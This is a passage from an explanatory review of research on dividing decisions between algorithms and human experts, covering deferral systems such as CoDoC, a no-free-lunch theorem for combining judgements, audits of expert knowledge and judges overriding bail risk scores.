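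In their tuberculosis study, Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka and five commercial systems that select patients for a laboratory test. With three of the systems, CoDoC raised specificity by between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points over the software alone, and a radiologist had to read the X-rays of roughly one in every three or four patients. CoDoC brought no improvement with the other two systems, which were much more accurate than the radiologists. The researchers then gave it an unfair advantage by letting it learn from the test cases and use up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral, but there was still almost nothing to gain. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

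All these results come from historical records. The simulations assume that clinicians would read a deferred scan exactly as they had in the past, without knowing that it was difficult for the software. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that only prospective studies can establish how clinicians would work with the system.

Later researchers have applied the idea to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* cites CoDoC as a precedent and describes a system for grading liver scarring. Its algorithm was better at diagnosing early scarring, while radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most severe stage. Dividing the scans between them reduced the number that needed a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%.

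A related mammography system sorts the software's answers into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and advises radiologists to use their own judgement on the uncertain ones. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that average sensitivity was 95% with this guidance, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without assistance. Specificity did not differ significantly. The set of mammograms must have contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, since about a third of those that unassisted readers cleared were cancers. The radiologists also remained responsible for every case, so the results don't show what would happen if the software decided the reliable cases on its own.

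### Limited expert time and several experts

An institution may know how many cases its experts can read without knowing how much a reading must improve the chance of a correct decision to be worthwhile. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) proved that, when the number of readings is limited, the best policy is to ask about the cases where the expert's input is expected to reduce errors most. In the four-case example, the expert raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.25 in case C, 0.10 in case A and 0.02 in case D, and lowers it in case B. If there is time for only 100 readings, all of them should go to the C cases. This limit has the same effect as raising the improvement that a reading must exceed from 0.05 to 0.10, which rules out the A cases.

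The burden of deferring another case can change during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer? (2026)* studies systems in which deferred cases join a queue for the experts, so that burden depends on how many cases are already waiting. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation (2026)* sets lower and upper limits on the experts' workload and allows their accuracy to vary with it.

Asking an expert for a complete decision can also waste what the expert knows. Pugnana and colleagues imagine four possible diagnoses that depend on two facts, such as a patient's vital signs and spoken medical history. The algorithm has only the vital signs and the expert uses only the history, and either fact alone narrows the diagnosis to two possibilities. The algorithm and the expert are each right half the time, and no deferral rule based on the vital signs can do better. If the expert instead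 tells the algorithm the history, the combination is always right. Real experts usually see more than one fact, so the example exaggerates the gain, but it shows that choosing between two answers can't recover information that neither answer contains.

An institution can also ask experts about only parts of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the assessment of about 3,400 scientific papers into ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity. A language model assessed all ten, and human assessments replaced or supplemented the model's on only some of them. This method predicted the papers' final review scores about as well as full human assessments did, with 20–30% of the human input. However, review scores may not be a good measure of a paper's merit.

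When several experts are available, the optimal rule is similar. The system finds the expert most likely to be right about the case, and defers to that expert if the algorithm is less likely to be right. Training such a system is harder because standard methods need every expert's answer to every training case to learn which cases each expert handles well. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that collects at most one expert's answer per case. It keeps a set of deferral rules that still fit the evidence, and is more likely to request an expert's answer when those rules give different results for that expert. In the paper's tests, the method matched the accuracy of the standard approach with less than 40% of the expert answers.

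Adding experts can also distort the surrogate loss. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) analysed methods that, like Mozannar and Sontag's, divide a single 100% among all the diagnoses and experts. In these methods, a training case on which three experts are right counts four times as much as one on which none is right, so easy cases can dominate the training. An earlier remedy rewards only the correct expert who already has the highest score. This lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so a specialist in a rare disease may never receive the cases that only they can solve.

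Montreuil and colleagues made a separate estimate for each expert that doesn't compete with the others. In experiments with simulated data, their method preserved the rare specialists. It also beat the standard method in all 36 matched comparisons on a collection of clothing images, but those results may not carry over to a hospital department.

### How many expert evaluations it takes to justify automation

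Before automating any cases, an institution needs evidence that the algorithm's error rate on them will stay below an acceptable limit. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, calculated how many of the algorithm's answers experts must check first. The number depends mainly on the gap between the true error rate and the limit. If the limit is 5%, approving a system with a 1% error rate takes far fewer checks than approving one with a 4% error rate. The required number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of checks. In a simulation, a gap of five percentage points required 600 checks, and a gap of one point required 16,300. Cho and Sun also proved that no method of choosing which answers to check can avoid this growth.

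Cho and Sun tried their method on questions about company financial reports. One language model wrote an answer, a second scored it and suggested corrections, and the process could repeat for up to ten rounds. The institution would release an answer without human review if the score was high enough. Cho and Sun required 90% confidence that the chosen rule would keep errors among the released answers to 5% or less. With 1,000 expert evaluations, their method approved a rule in 3 of 30 repetitions and on average automated 2.5% of the questions. With 5,000 evaluations, it automated 24.2%. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong in both cases.

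Relying on the second model's scores alone worked badly. A rule that released answers after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 automated 76.9% of the questions, but 5.7% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring three perfect scores in a row met the limit but automated only 1.3% of the questions.

On a harder set of questions, one rule had an observed error rate of 1.5%, but 800 evaluations were never enough to approve it under the 5% limit, partly because only some of them concerned answers the rule would release. A small clinic with good software could face the same problem, and might have to pool its evidence with other clinics or keep its experts on every case. The guarantee also covers only future cases that resemble the ones the experts checked.

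### Where the estimates go wrong

Many neural networks are overconfident, so their scores overstate *a*. Suppose the algorithm reports 0.95 in case A when its true chance of being right is 0.80. The system would compare 0.95 with the expert's 0.85 after costs and keep a case it should defer. Recalibrating the scores on recent cases can correct this error, but only while new cases resemble the recent ones.

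New kinds of case are harder to handle because a score can look normal while its meaning has changed. Doku distinguishes between uncertainty from missing data, as with a patient who has few past records, and uncertainty from a changing world. Confidence scores based on the amount of data worked well for the first kind. On film ratings that changed over time, raising the threshold on such a score lowered accuracy as often as setting cases aside at random did. Measuring disagreement among several models, or accounting for how recent the data were, helped but didn't fully solve the problem. Film ratings are very different from medical data, but a hospital that buys a new scanner could have the same problem if its thousands of past images are no longer a good guide to the new ones.

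Tuning on local data can recover some of the lost performance. When Dvijotham and colleagues applied their mammography software to a US population it had not been trained on, its accuracy fell. They then retuned CoDoC on local cases and left the software unchanged. The combination's specificity was 3.2 percentage points higher than the radiologists', its sensitivity was similar, and it needed 55% fewer human readings. The team also reports improvements after tuning on only 40 local cases, which is encouraging but a weak basis for clinical policy.

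Estimates of *e* are least reliable when there are few recorded expert answers. A screening programme may have thousands of opinions about healthy patients but only a few dozen about patients with cancer, and the cancers determine how many cases a deferral rule will miss. Combining records from many experts helps if their errors are similar. CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every individual reader in the English test, including readers whose opinions were not used in its training. The records can also become less useful once the system is running, because experts no longer give opinions on the automated cases and the institution can't tell whether experts have become better than the algorithm at some of them. Sending a random sample of these cases to experts would keep the estimates current, but it would take up some of the time that automation was meant to save.

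Average accuracy can also hide harm to particular groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups (2020)* showed that handing low-confidence cases to experts can improve overall accuracy on the remaining cases while widening the gap between groups. Suppose an algorithm is right about 810 of 900 patients in a large group and 70 of 100 in a small one, so its overall accuracy is 88%. The system hands over patients whose predictions fall below a confidence threshold. In the large group, these are 150 patients, including 70 of the algorithm's 90 errors. In the small group, they are 40 patients, including only 10 of the 30 errors, because the algorithm is often confident when it is wrong about this group. Accuracy on the automated cases rises to 95% overall and 97% in the large group, but falls from 70% to 67% in the small one.

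Deferring more cases from the small group would help only if the experts treat that group well. Madras and colleagues point out that when a judge is biased against a group, a less biased algorithm should defer fewer of that group's cases, even if its predictions for them are uncertain. Their training method can penalize differences between groups in the false positive or false negative rates of the final decisions, whether the algorithm or the expert makes them. In tests with simulated decision-makers, including strongly biased ones, the method made the whole system more accurate, fairer or both.

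A deferral rule may also adjust to such differences without information about the groups. In the English mammography data, the software's specificity was much worse than the human reader's for women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases, although it was not given their ages. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but for these women the combination still did no better than the human reader alone.

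## Can any rule guarantee that the division does better than either alone?

Learning to defer requires past cases that both the algorithm and the expert answered. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that without such records, no rule for combining their judgments is safe, even when both give calibrated probabilities. For example, a hospital can't safely follow whichever of the algorithm and the doctor is more confident about a disease, or average their probabilities.

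### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions. Each party gives a calibrated probability and, alone, would answer yes above 50% and no below it. A rule turns the two probabilities into a single answer, and always gives the same answer for the same pair. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the weaker party, whatever cases arrive. This is a weak requirement, since a hospital would want a rule that is more accurate than the stronger party. Even so, they proved that every reliable rule must follow the same party in essentially every case, and may depart from it only when the other party is certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

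An invented example with 20 cases shows the difficulty. The two hospitals in the table receive identical probabilities but have different patients.

| Cases | Algorithm's probability | Expert's probability | Positive at hospital A | Positive at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |

At hospital A, the algorithm gives ten cases a probability of 0.8, and eight of them are positive. It gives the other ten a probability of 0.3, and three of them are positive. It is therefore calibrated, and it is right about 15 of the 20 cases, or 75%. The same is true of the expert. They disagree on four cases, all of which are negative. In each, the party that gives 0.8 is more confident, because 0.8 is further from 0.5 than 0.3 is. Following the more confident party means answering yes to all four, which lowers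 accuracy to 65%. Averaging has the same result, because the average of 0.8 and 0.3 is 0.55, which also means answering yes. Following the less confident party when they disagree raises accuracy to 85%.

Nobody at hospital A could discover this from the two parties' separate records. At hospital B, both parties are again calibrated and 75% accurate, but the four disputed cases are positive, so following the more confident party gives 85% accuracy and following the less confident one gives 65%. A rule that uses only the probabilities has to treat the two hospitals alike. Telling the hospitals apart requires joint records, which show both parties' answers to the same cases and the outcomes.

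In their proof, Peng and colleagues take any rule that sometimes overrules the algorithm and sometimes the expert, and construct a set of cases on which it makes more errors than the better of the two. Suppose a rule answers yes when the algorithm gives a probability of 0.8 and the expert 0.3. The set contains 7 negative cases with those probabilities. It also has 28 positive cases that look the same to the algorithm but that the expert is certain about, and 3 positive cases that look the same to the expert but that the algorithm is certain about. Both parties are calibrated. The algorithm makes 7 errors and the expert 3, while the rule makes at least 7. If the rule also answers yes when the probabilities are reversed, it makes at least 7 errors on a second set in which the algorithm and expert swap roles. Over both sets, each party makes 10 errors in 76 cases and the rule makes at least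 14.

The confidence thresholds that many deferral systems use can also fail in this way. Suppose an algorithm makes 5 errors on 100 photographs for which its confidence is 95%, and 30 errors on another 100 for which its confidence is 70%. A doctor makes 2 errors on the first group and 40 on the second. If the clinic uses the algorithm for every photograph above 90% confidence and gives the rest to the doctor, the total is 45 errors, compared with 35 for the algorithm alone and 42 for the doctor alone.

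A rule for combining judgements can work well in most hospitals and still lack a guarantee. The theorem also assumes that answers are scored as right or wrong. If the hospital scores probabilities by their squared distance from the truth, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate of the two. Peng and colleagues left open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers.

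### What escapes the theorem

The exception for certainty permits one arrangement with a guarantee, in which one party decides every case and the other may overrule it only when certain. For example, a radiologist might overrule software that has mistaken a shirt button for a tumour. Being nearly certain is not enough, because a probability that is correct on average can be badly wrong for the cases on which the other party disagrees. At hospital A, 80% of the cases that the algorithm scores at 0.8 are positive, but none of the cases in that group that the expert scores at 0.3 are. A calibrated probability of 1 can't fail in this way, since every case that receives it is positive. But real experts are sometimes certain and wrong, and the guarantee doesn't cover those mistakes.

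Independent errors can also make a combination safe, as Condorcet showed for jury votes in 1785. If three jurors vote independently and each is right 75% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. At hospital A, though, the algorithm and the expert miss the same three positive cases, whereas independent errors would coincide on only about one case in 20. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody can ensure that a person's errors and an algorithm's are independent. The same blurred scan may lead both to err.

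Errors that tend to go in opposite directions are better still. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied an expert who must estimate a quantity with help from an AI system of unknown accuracy. If the AI tends to guess too low when the expert guesses too high, and the expert can count on some minimum link between its predictions and the truth, then giving the AI a little weight is sure to reduce the average squared error. If the two tend to err in the same direction, a guaranteed improvement is possible only when

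*γ* < *δ* × *s*

Here *γ* is the largest covariance between the two parties' errors that the expert considers possible, and *δ* is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) The remaining term, *s*, is the share of the variation in the expert's own estimates that is noise. A very accurate expert has a small *s*, and so can safely gain little from an AI that makes similar mistakes.

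Byun and Wilder found that people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models make similar mistakes. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Prompting the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but no other prompt they tried made either negative. Even with the negative correlation, the safe combination had only about 6% less squared error than the human predictions after recalibration. Doctors and diagnostic software may make less similar errors than these forecasters and models, but a hospital would have to measure that.

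Joint records are the more practical solution, because they show who was right when the expert and the algorithm disagreed. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out when the combination beats both parties, assuming the final decision always accepts an answer they share. It does so if and only if two conditions hold. The expert must be right more than half the time when the final decision sides with the expert against the algorithm, and the algorithm must be right more than half the time when the decision sides with the algorithm.

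Campagner and colleagues applied this analysis to seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the output of a real or simulated AI system, and then made a final decision. In three of the studies, the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who kept their own answer against its advice were wrong more often than right. For example, radiologists reading knee scans kept their own answer against a simulated AI's advice 440 times and were right 202 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI. In a study of bowel lesions with a real AI system, doctors who kept their own answer were right 954 times out of 1,205. Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% for their first answers and 73% for the AI.

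The theorem also assumes that the parties state their probabilities only once. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, analysed parties who take turns revising their predictions after hearing each other's, without sharing the facts behind them. Over many cases, the final predictions have about as little squared error as the best linear formula that uses both parties' facts. The parties still need shared experience, because each has to learn from outcomes how to respond to the other's predictions. Some information also cannot be recovered by exchanging predictions. Suppose two unrelated warning signs each occur in half of all patients, the disease occurs in exactly those patients who have only one of the signs, and each party sees a different sign. Both will put the chance of disease at 50%, and neither will learn anything from the other's prediction.

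### When expert knowledge is worth a consultation

Joint records can show that an expert knows something the algorithm doesn't, and researchers have designed audits to test for such knowledge. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that a positive result is not enough to justify a consultation. A doctor's opinion may improve the estimate of how likely a disease is without changing the treatment, in which case the consultation wastes the doctor's time.

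Shah and colleagues measure the value of an expert's opinion by its "boundary regret". They start with the action the hospital would take based on the algorithm's probability alone. They then update the probability with the expert's opinion and calculate how much the hospital would lose by keeping that action instead of switching to the best one. The loss is zero unless the opinion moves the probability across the threshold at which the best action changes. The average boundary regret over the opinions the expert might give equals the value of asking. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

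Suppose an algorithm puts a patient's chance of disease at 0.30. A quarter of the time, an expert's opinion would raise this to 0.60, and otherwise it would lower it to 0.20. The average is still 0.30, as it must be if the probabilities are consistent. If a missed disease and a needless treatment are equally bad, the hospital should treat when the probability is above 1/2. Without the expert, it would leave this patient untreated. When the expert raises the probability to 0.60, treating is right 60% of the time and not treating 40%, so switching to treatment raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.20. Since this happens in a quarter of cases, consulting the expert adds an average of one correct decision for every 20 such patients.

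Now suppose that the expert knows just as much, but a missed disease is five times as bad as a needless treatment. The threshold falls to 1/6, because at that probability the expected harm from each error is the same. The hospital would treat the patient at 0.30, and also at 0.60 and 0.20, so the consultation is worth nothing. If instead a needless treatment is five times as bad as a missed disease, the threshold is 5/6. The hospital would not treat at any of the three probabilities, so the consultation is again worth nothing.

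Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays. They paired an existing algorithm with five radiologists who had each looked for five conditions, giving 25 reader-task pairs. The reference standard for each radiologist was the majority view of the other four. For each pair, they estimated how much the radiologist's answer improved the prediction on each image and how much it improved the decision. A correlation near 1 between the two improvements would mean that the most informative answers were also the most useful. They used the same three thresholds as in the example above.

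| Worse error | Threshold | Average correlation | Pairs with a positive correlation | Strongest disagreements with no effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 0.48 | 25 of 25 | 11% |
| Missed disease, five times | 1/6 | −0.05 | 15 of 25 | 28% |
| False alarm, five times | 5/6 | −0.11 | 0 of 7 | 97% |

The last column covers the 10% of images on which the radiologist and the algorithm disagreed most. At a threshold of 5/6, almost none of these disagreements would have changed the decision, and in 18 of the 25 pairs the radiologist's answer had no estimated value on any image. The correlation for that threshold therefore comes from only the other seven pairs.

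The team also compared ways of choosing images for a limited number of expert readings. When both kinds of error were weighted equally and experts could read 10% of the images, choosing by expected boundary regret raised the share of correct decisions by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 7.4 points for choosing the images closest to the threshold and 4.6 points for choosing those on which the radiologist's answer was likely to be most informative. At the 1/6 threshold, boundary regret usually tied with choosing the images closest to the threshold. At 5/6, no method gained much.

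These gains partly reflect a weak algorithm. Having experts read half the images raised accuracy by 33 points, so the algorithm alone must have been wrong on at least a third of all the images. When Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis with very accurate algorithms that classify everyday pictures, about 95% of the strongest disagreements had no effect on the decision, whatever the threshold. Boundary regret also depends on accurate probability estimates. In a simulation, a systematic error in these estimates could make many useless consultations look useful.

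A hospital can't use the method until it has decided how bad each kind of error is. Shah and colleagues examined what would happen if a hospital considered a missed disease five times worse than the other error but chose images as though the two were equally bad. With readings for up to 20% of the images, it would have picked none of the images it would have chosen using the correct weights.

### Delegating cases that look the same

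Whoever assigns the cases may also be unable to tell which should go to the algorithm and which to the expert. Suppose software is right about 70% of patients with a certain kind of scan. A doctor is right about 95% of those who mention a telling symptom and 50% of the others, and the two groups are the same size. A system that assigns patients using only their scans will send them all to the doctor, who averages 72.5%. Sending the doctor only the patients with the symptom would raise accuracy to 82.5%, but the system can't identify them. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved that even the best deferral rule has this shortfall whenever facts hidden from the system determine which party is better. They add that the more finely a system can distinguish the cases where the expert does better, the closer it comes to making the expert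 unnecessary.

The problem also occurs in reverse, when a person decides whether to hand a case to an algorithm. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025), by Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, studies people who make this choice without seeing everything the algorithm sees. One of its numerical examples is recast here as a choice of drug doses. A doctor can tell from an interview which of four groups a patient belongs to, and software can tell which of four types a blood test shows. All 16 combinations are equally common, and the table gives the correct dose for each.

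| | Blood type of result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient group 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Patient group 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Patient group 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Patient group 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The doctor's best choice is the average dose for the patient's group, which is 40 for group 3 and 12 for the others. Software designed for all patients gives the average dose for the patient's test result. The average squared error is 204 for the doctor alone and 202 for the software alone. The software does better in groups 1, 2 and 4, while the doctor makes no errors in group 3. If the doctor keeps group 3 and delegates the rest to the software, the error falls to 54.5.

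With this form of delegation, a doctor who knows which party has the lower average error in each recognisable group, and always chooses that party, is guaranteed to do at least as well overall as either party alone. The doctor doesn't need to know which party is right about an individual patient.

Greenwood and colleagues show that changing the software can reduce the combined error further. The doctor never delegates Group 3 patients to the software, but they still distort its doses. If the designer leaves them out, the software can fit the other groups much better, and the combined error falls from 54.5 to 5.3. The redesigned software would be worse on its own, with an error of 268 instead of 202, so a hospital that compares products by their accuracy on all patients could buy the one that works less well with its doctors.

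Greenwood and colleagues proved that no efficient method can find the best design in every situation, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Efficient methods do exist for some simpler situations, such as when one party has only a few facts that the other lacks. A developer could also release general software, see which cases users delegate, retrain it on those cases and repeat. This process always settles on a design, but not necessarily the best one. In one example it produced software whose actions were nearly the opposite of the best design's, though it came close to the best result in simulations with simple linear relationships and many facts. A company that instead tries to maximise use of its product may make software that people delegate to more often but that leaves the combined decisions less accurate.

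The guarantee depends on the doctor knowing where the software does better. Greenwood and colleagues assume that users learn this from experience, but acknowledge that people may prefer to keep control or may distrust algorithms. Specialised software also makes a mistaken handover more harmful. If the doctor in the example wrongly delegated group 3 as well, the combined error would be 202 with the general software and 268 with the redesigned software, compared with 204 if the doctor used no software.

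## What do experts know that the algorithm does not?

Handing a case to an expert helps only if the expert has something the algorithm lacks. Paul Meehl gave the classic example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the book that opened the debate over experts and formulas. Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, no sensible person would still rely on the formula. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred among the hundreds of people whose records were used to build it.

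Experts who distrust formulas have appealed to broken legs ever since, but the evidence gives them little support. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts with formulas or other fixed rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. Experts did relatively worse when they had information from a clinical interview, even though an interview is where one would expect them to hear about broken legs.

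Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that exceptions to a formula do exist, but people see far too many of them, so their mistaken corrections outnumber the good ones. Suppose a formula answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong. An expert who overrides 10 answers, 3 of which were wrong, fixes 3 errors and adds 7, which brings the total to 14. To reduce the number of errors, the expert would have to be right in more than half of the overrides, which means finding cases where the formula errs at more than five times its usual rate.

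### An audit that swaps decisions

A doctor can be less accurate than an algorithm and still know something useful. For example, a patient's risk might depend on a blood result and on something the patient says. The algorithm weighs the blood result precisely but has no record of the conversation. The doctor has both facts but treats each crudely, as either good or bad. The algorithm may well make fewer errors, yet only the doctor's answer reflects what the patient said. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) uses a mathematical version of this example to argue that greater accuracy isn't enough to justify automation.

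Their audit looks for pairs of past patients with identical recorded facts, whom any algorithm using those facts must treat alike. Suppose doctors admitted one patient in a pair and sent the other home, and only one of them turned out to need admission. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the recorded facts, they would admit the wrong patient as often as the right one. The researchers swap the decisions within randomly chosen pairs, count the errors, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the swapped decisions hardly ever do as well as the real ones, the doctors probably used information that isn't in the records.

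Alur and colleagues applied the audit to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals. Doctors there can consult the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for factors such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. Guidelines suggest that patients with a score of 0 or 1 can go home. The researchers counted patients as needing admission if they required an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this definition.

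| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Patients scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Patients scoring above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Patients scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The audit suggests that the doctors do add something, even though a hospital might conclude from these figures that they add very little. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have changed the number of errors in only 44, and in 42 of those it would have added errors. Someone tossing a coin would do as well as the doctors less than once in ten billion attempts.

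However, the audit covers only the nine facts behind the score. A doctor may have learned that a patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but don't count towards the score. A better algorithm could include that fact if someone recorded it. The result therefore shows that there is more to know about these patients, but not that only a person can know it. Admission itself could also affect who meets the definition of needing it, because a patient has to be in hospital to receive an urgent procedure there. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist decides on the procedure and that readmissions reveal many of the patients whom doctors wrongly sent home, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

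### Finding the patients who need the doctor

To divide the work, a hospital also has to know which patients benefit from the doctor's knowledge. Comparing patients for whom all nine facts are identical helps little, because a random sample of 2,893 of these patients contained 669 different combinations of the facts, and most combinations belonged to only a handful of people. Alur, Laine and colleagues therefore formed larger groups in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024). They call a group indistinguishable if no algorithm of a chosen type can usefully separate its higher-risk members from its lower-risk ones. They chose decision trees with at most three yes-or-no questions in a row, which produced seven groups.

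Within such a group, the algorithm can do little better than give everyone the same risk. Alur and colleagues proved that adding the expert's judgement then reduces the average squared error by at least

4 × (covariance between the expert's judgement and the outcome)²

apart from a small allowance for groups that are only approximately indistinguishable. Suppose 40 of the 100 patients in a group need admission, and the doctors admit 50 patients, including 30 of those 40. An algorithm that gives everyone a 40% risk has an average squared error of 0.24. If the hospital instead gives the admitted patients a risk of 60% and the others 20%, the error falls to 0.20. The covariance is 0.30 − (0.40 × 0.50) = 0.10, and four times its square is 0.04, which is exactly the improvement.

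The improvement was much smaller on the 724 patients set aside for testing. The doctors' decisions still tracked outcomes within the groups, but using them lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors' judgement seemed most useful in one group. If the hospital left only that group to doctors and made the same decision for everyone in each of the other six, it would automate 86% of decisions. It would admit 53.6% of the patients who didn't need to stay, compared with the doctors' 77.0%. But it would admit only 97.4% of those who did, compared with the doctors' 99.7%, and guidelines ask for at least 99%. The researchers compared all 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients, so the ones that looked best would probably do worse on new patients.

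Experts may also see more in the same facts. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) studied eight leading algorithms for detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung. All eight reported a collapse on 148 of 500 chest X-rays. Three radiologists, who had only the X-rays, correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the healthy patients in this group. The radiologists therefore got information from the X-rays that was missing from the algorithms' unanimous answer.

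The radiologists did not make noticeably fewer errors than the algorithms, though. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the algorithms were right 106 times. Two of the radiologists were right 107 times and the third only 97 times, because they cleared some ill patients along with the healthy ones. The value of their knowledge depends on how harmful each kind of error is and, as Shah and colleagues showed, on whether that knowledge would change what the hospital does.

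### The outcomes that nobody sees

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and an algorithm can estimate the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Researchers can see how released defendants behaved, but not how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Because of this gap, called the selective labels problem, researchers cannot tell from the records whether an algorithm would have been wrong to release someone whom the judge jailed.

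An algorithm can look better than it is if we assume that jailed defendants would have offended at the same rate as released ones with similar records. Suppose 100 defendants have the same record, and the judge jails 20 of them who behave threateningly in court. Of the 80 released, eight offend, or 10%. If 10 of the jailed defendants would also have offended had they been released, the true risk for the whole group is 18%. An algorithm that predicted a 10% risk and released all 100 would underestimate the risk by 8 percentage points.

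*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) partly avoided the problem in New York City by comparing lenient and strict judges. Suppose one of each gets 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 misbehave before trial, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 136 do. The researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and let the algorithm jail the 100 it rates as riskiest. If 60 of those had misbehaved, 120 cases of misconduct remain among 800 releases, 16 fewer than under the strict judge. Every outcome in this comparison is known, because the algorithm only jails people whom a judge had released. In broader simulations, which required assumptions about the jailed defendants, the team estimated that an algorithm could reduce misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

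### Judges who override a risk score

Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges working without it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges who see a risk score and may overrule it. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

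A judge may override the algorithm simply because they prefer to release more people, or fewer. To separate that preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have had if it released the same share. The algorithm would release everyone whose score is below some cut-off, so they estimated its rate by extending the trend across judges who release different shares of that group. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of the group have a misconduct rate of 14% and judges who release 90% have a rate of 15%, so releasing the whole group should give a rate of about 16%. The method works because the court assigns judges to cases more or less by chance, so every judge gets a similar mix of defendants.

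By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random. Dawes and his co-authors would have predicted this. Yet the remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so some overrides did draw on useful information that the algorithm lacked, like the broken leg. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crime.

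The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the facts it used. They differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more unrelated low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

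Judges in this city usually made up their minds before the hearing, from a written report, so the good judges' advantage did not come from seeing defendants in person. The report also listed details the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. A future algorithm could use much of that information. Putting judges under more pressure seems less promising. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed.

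### Call screeners and a faulty score

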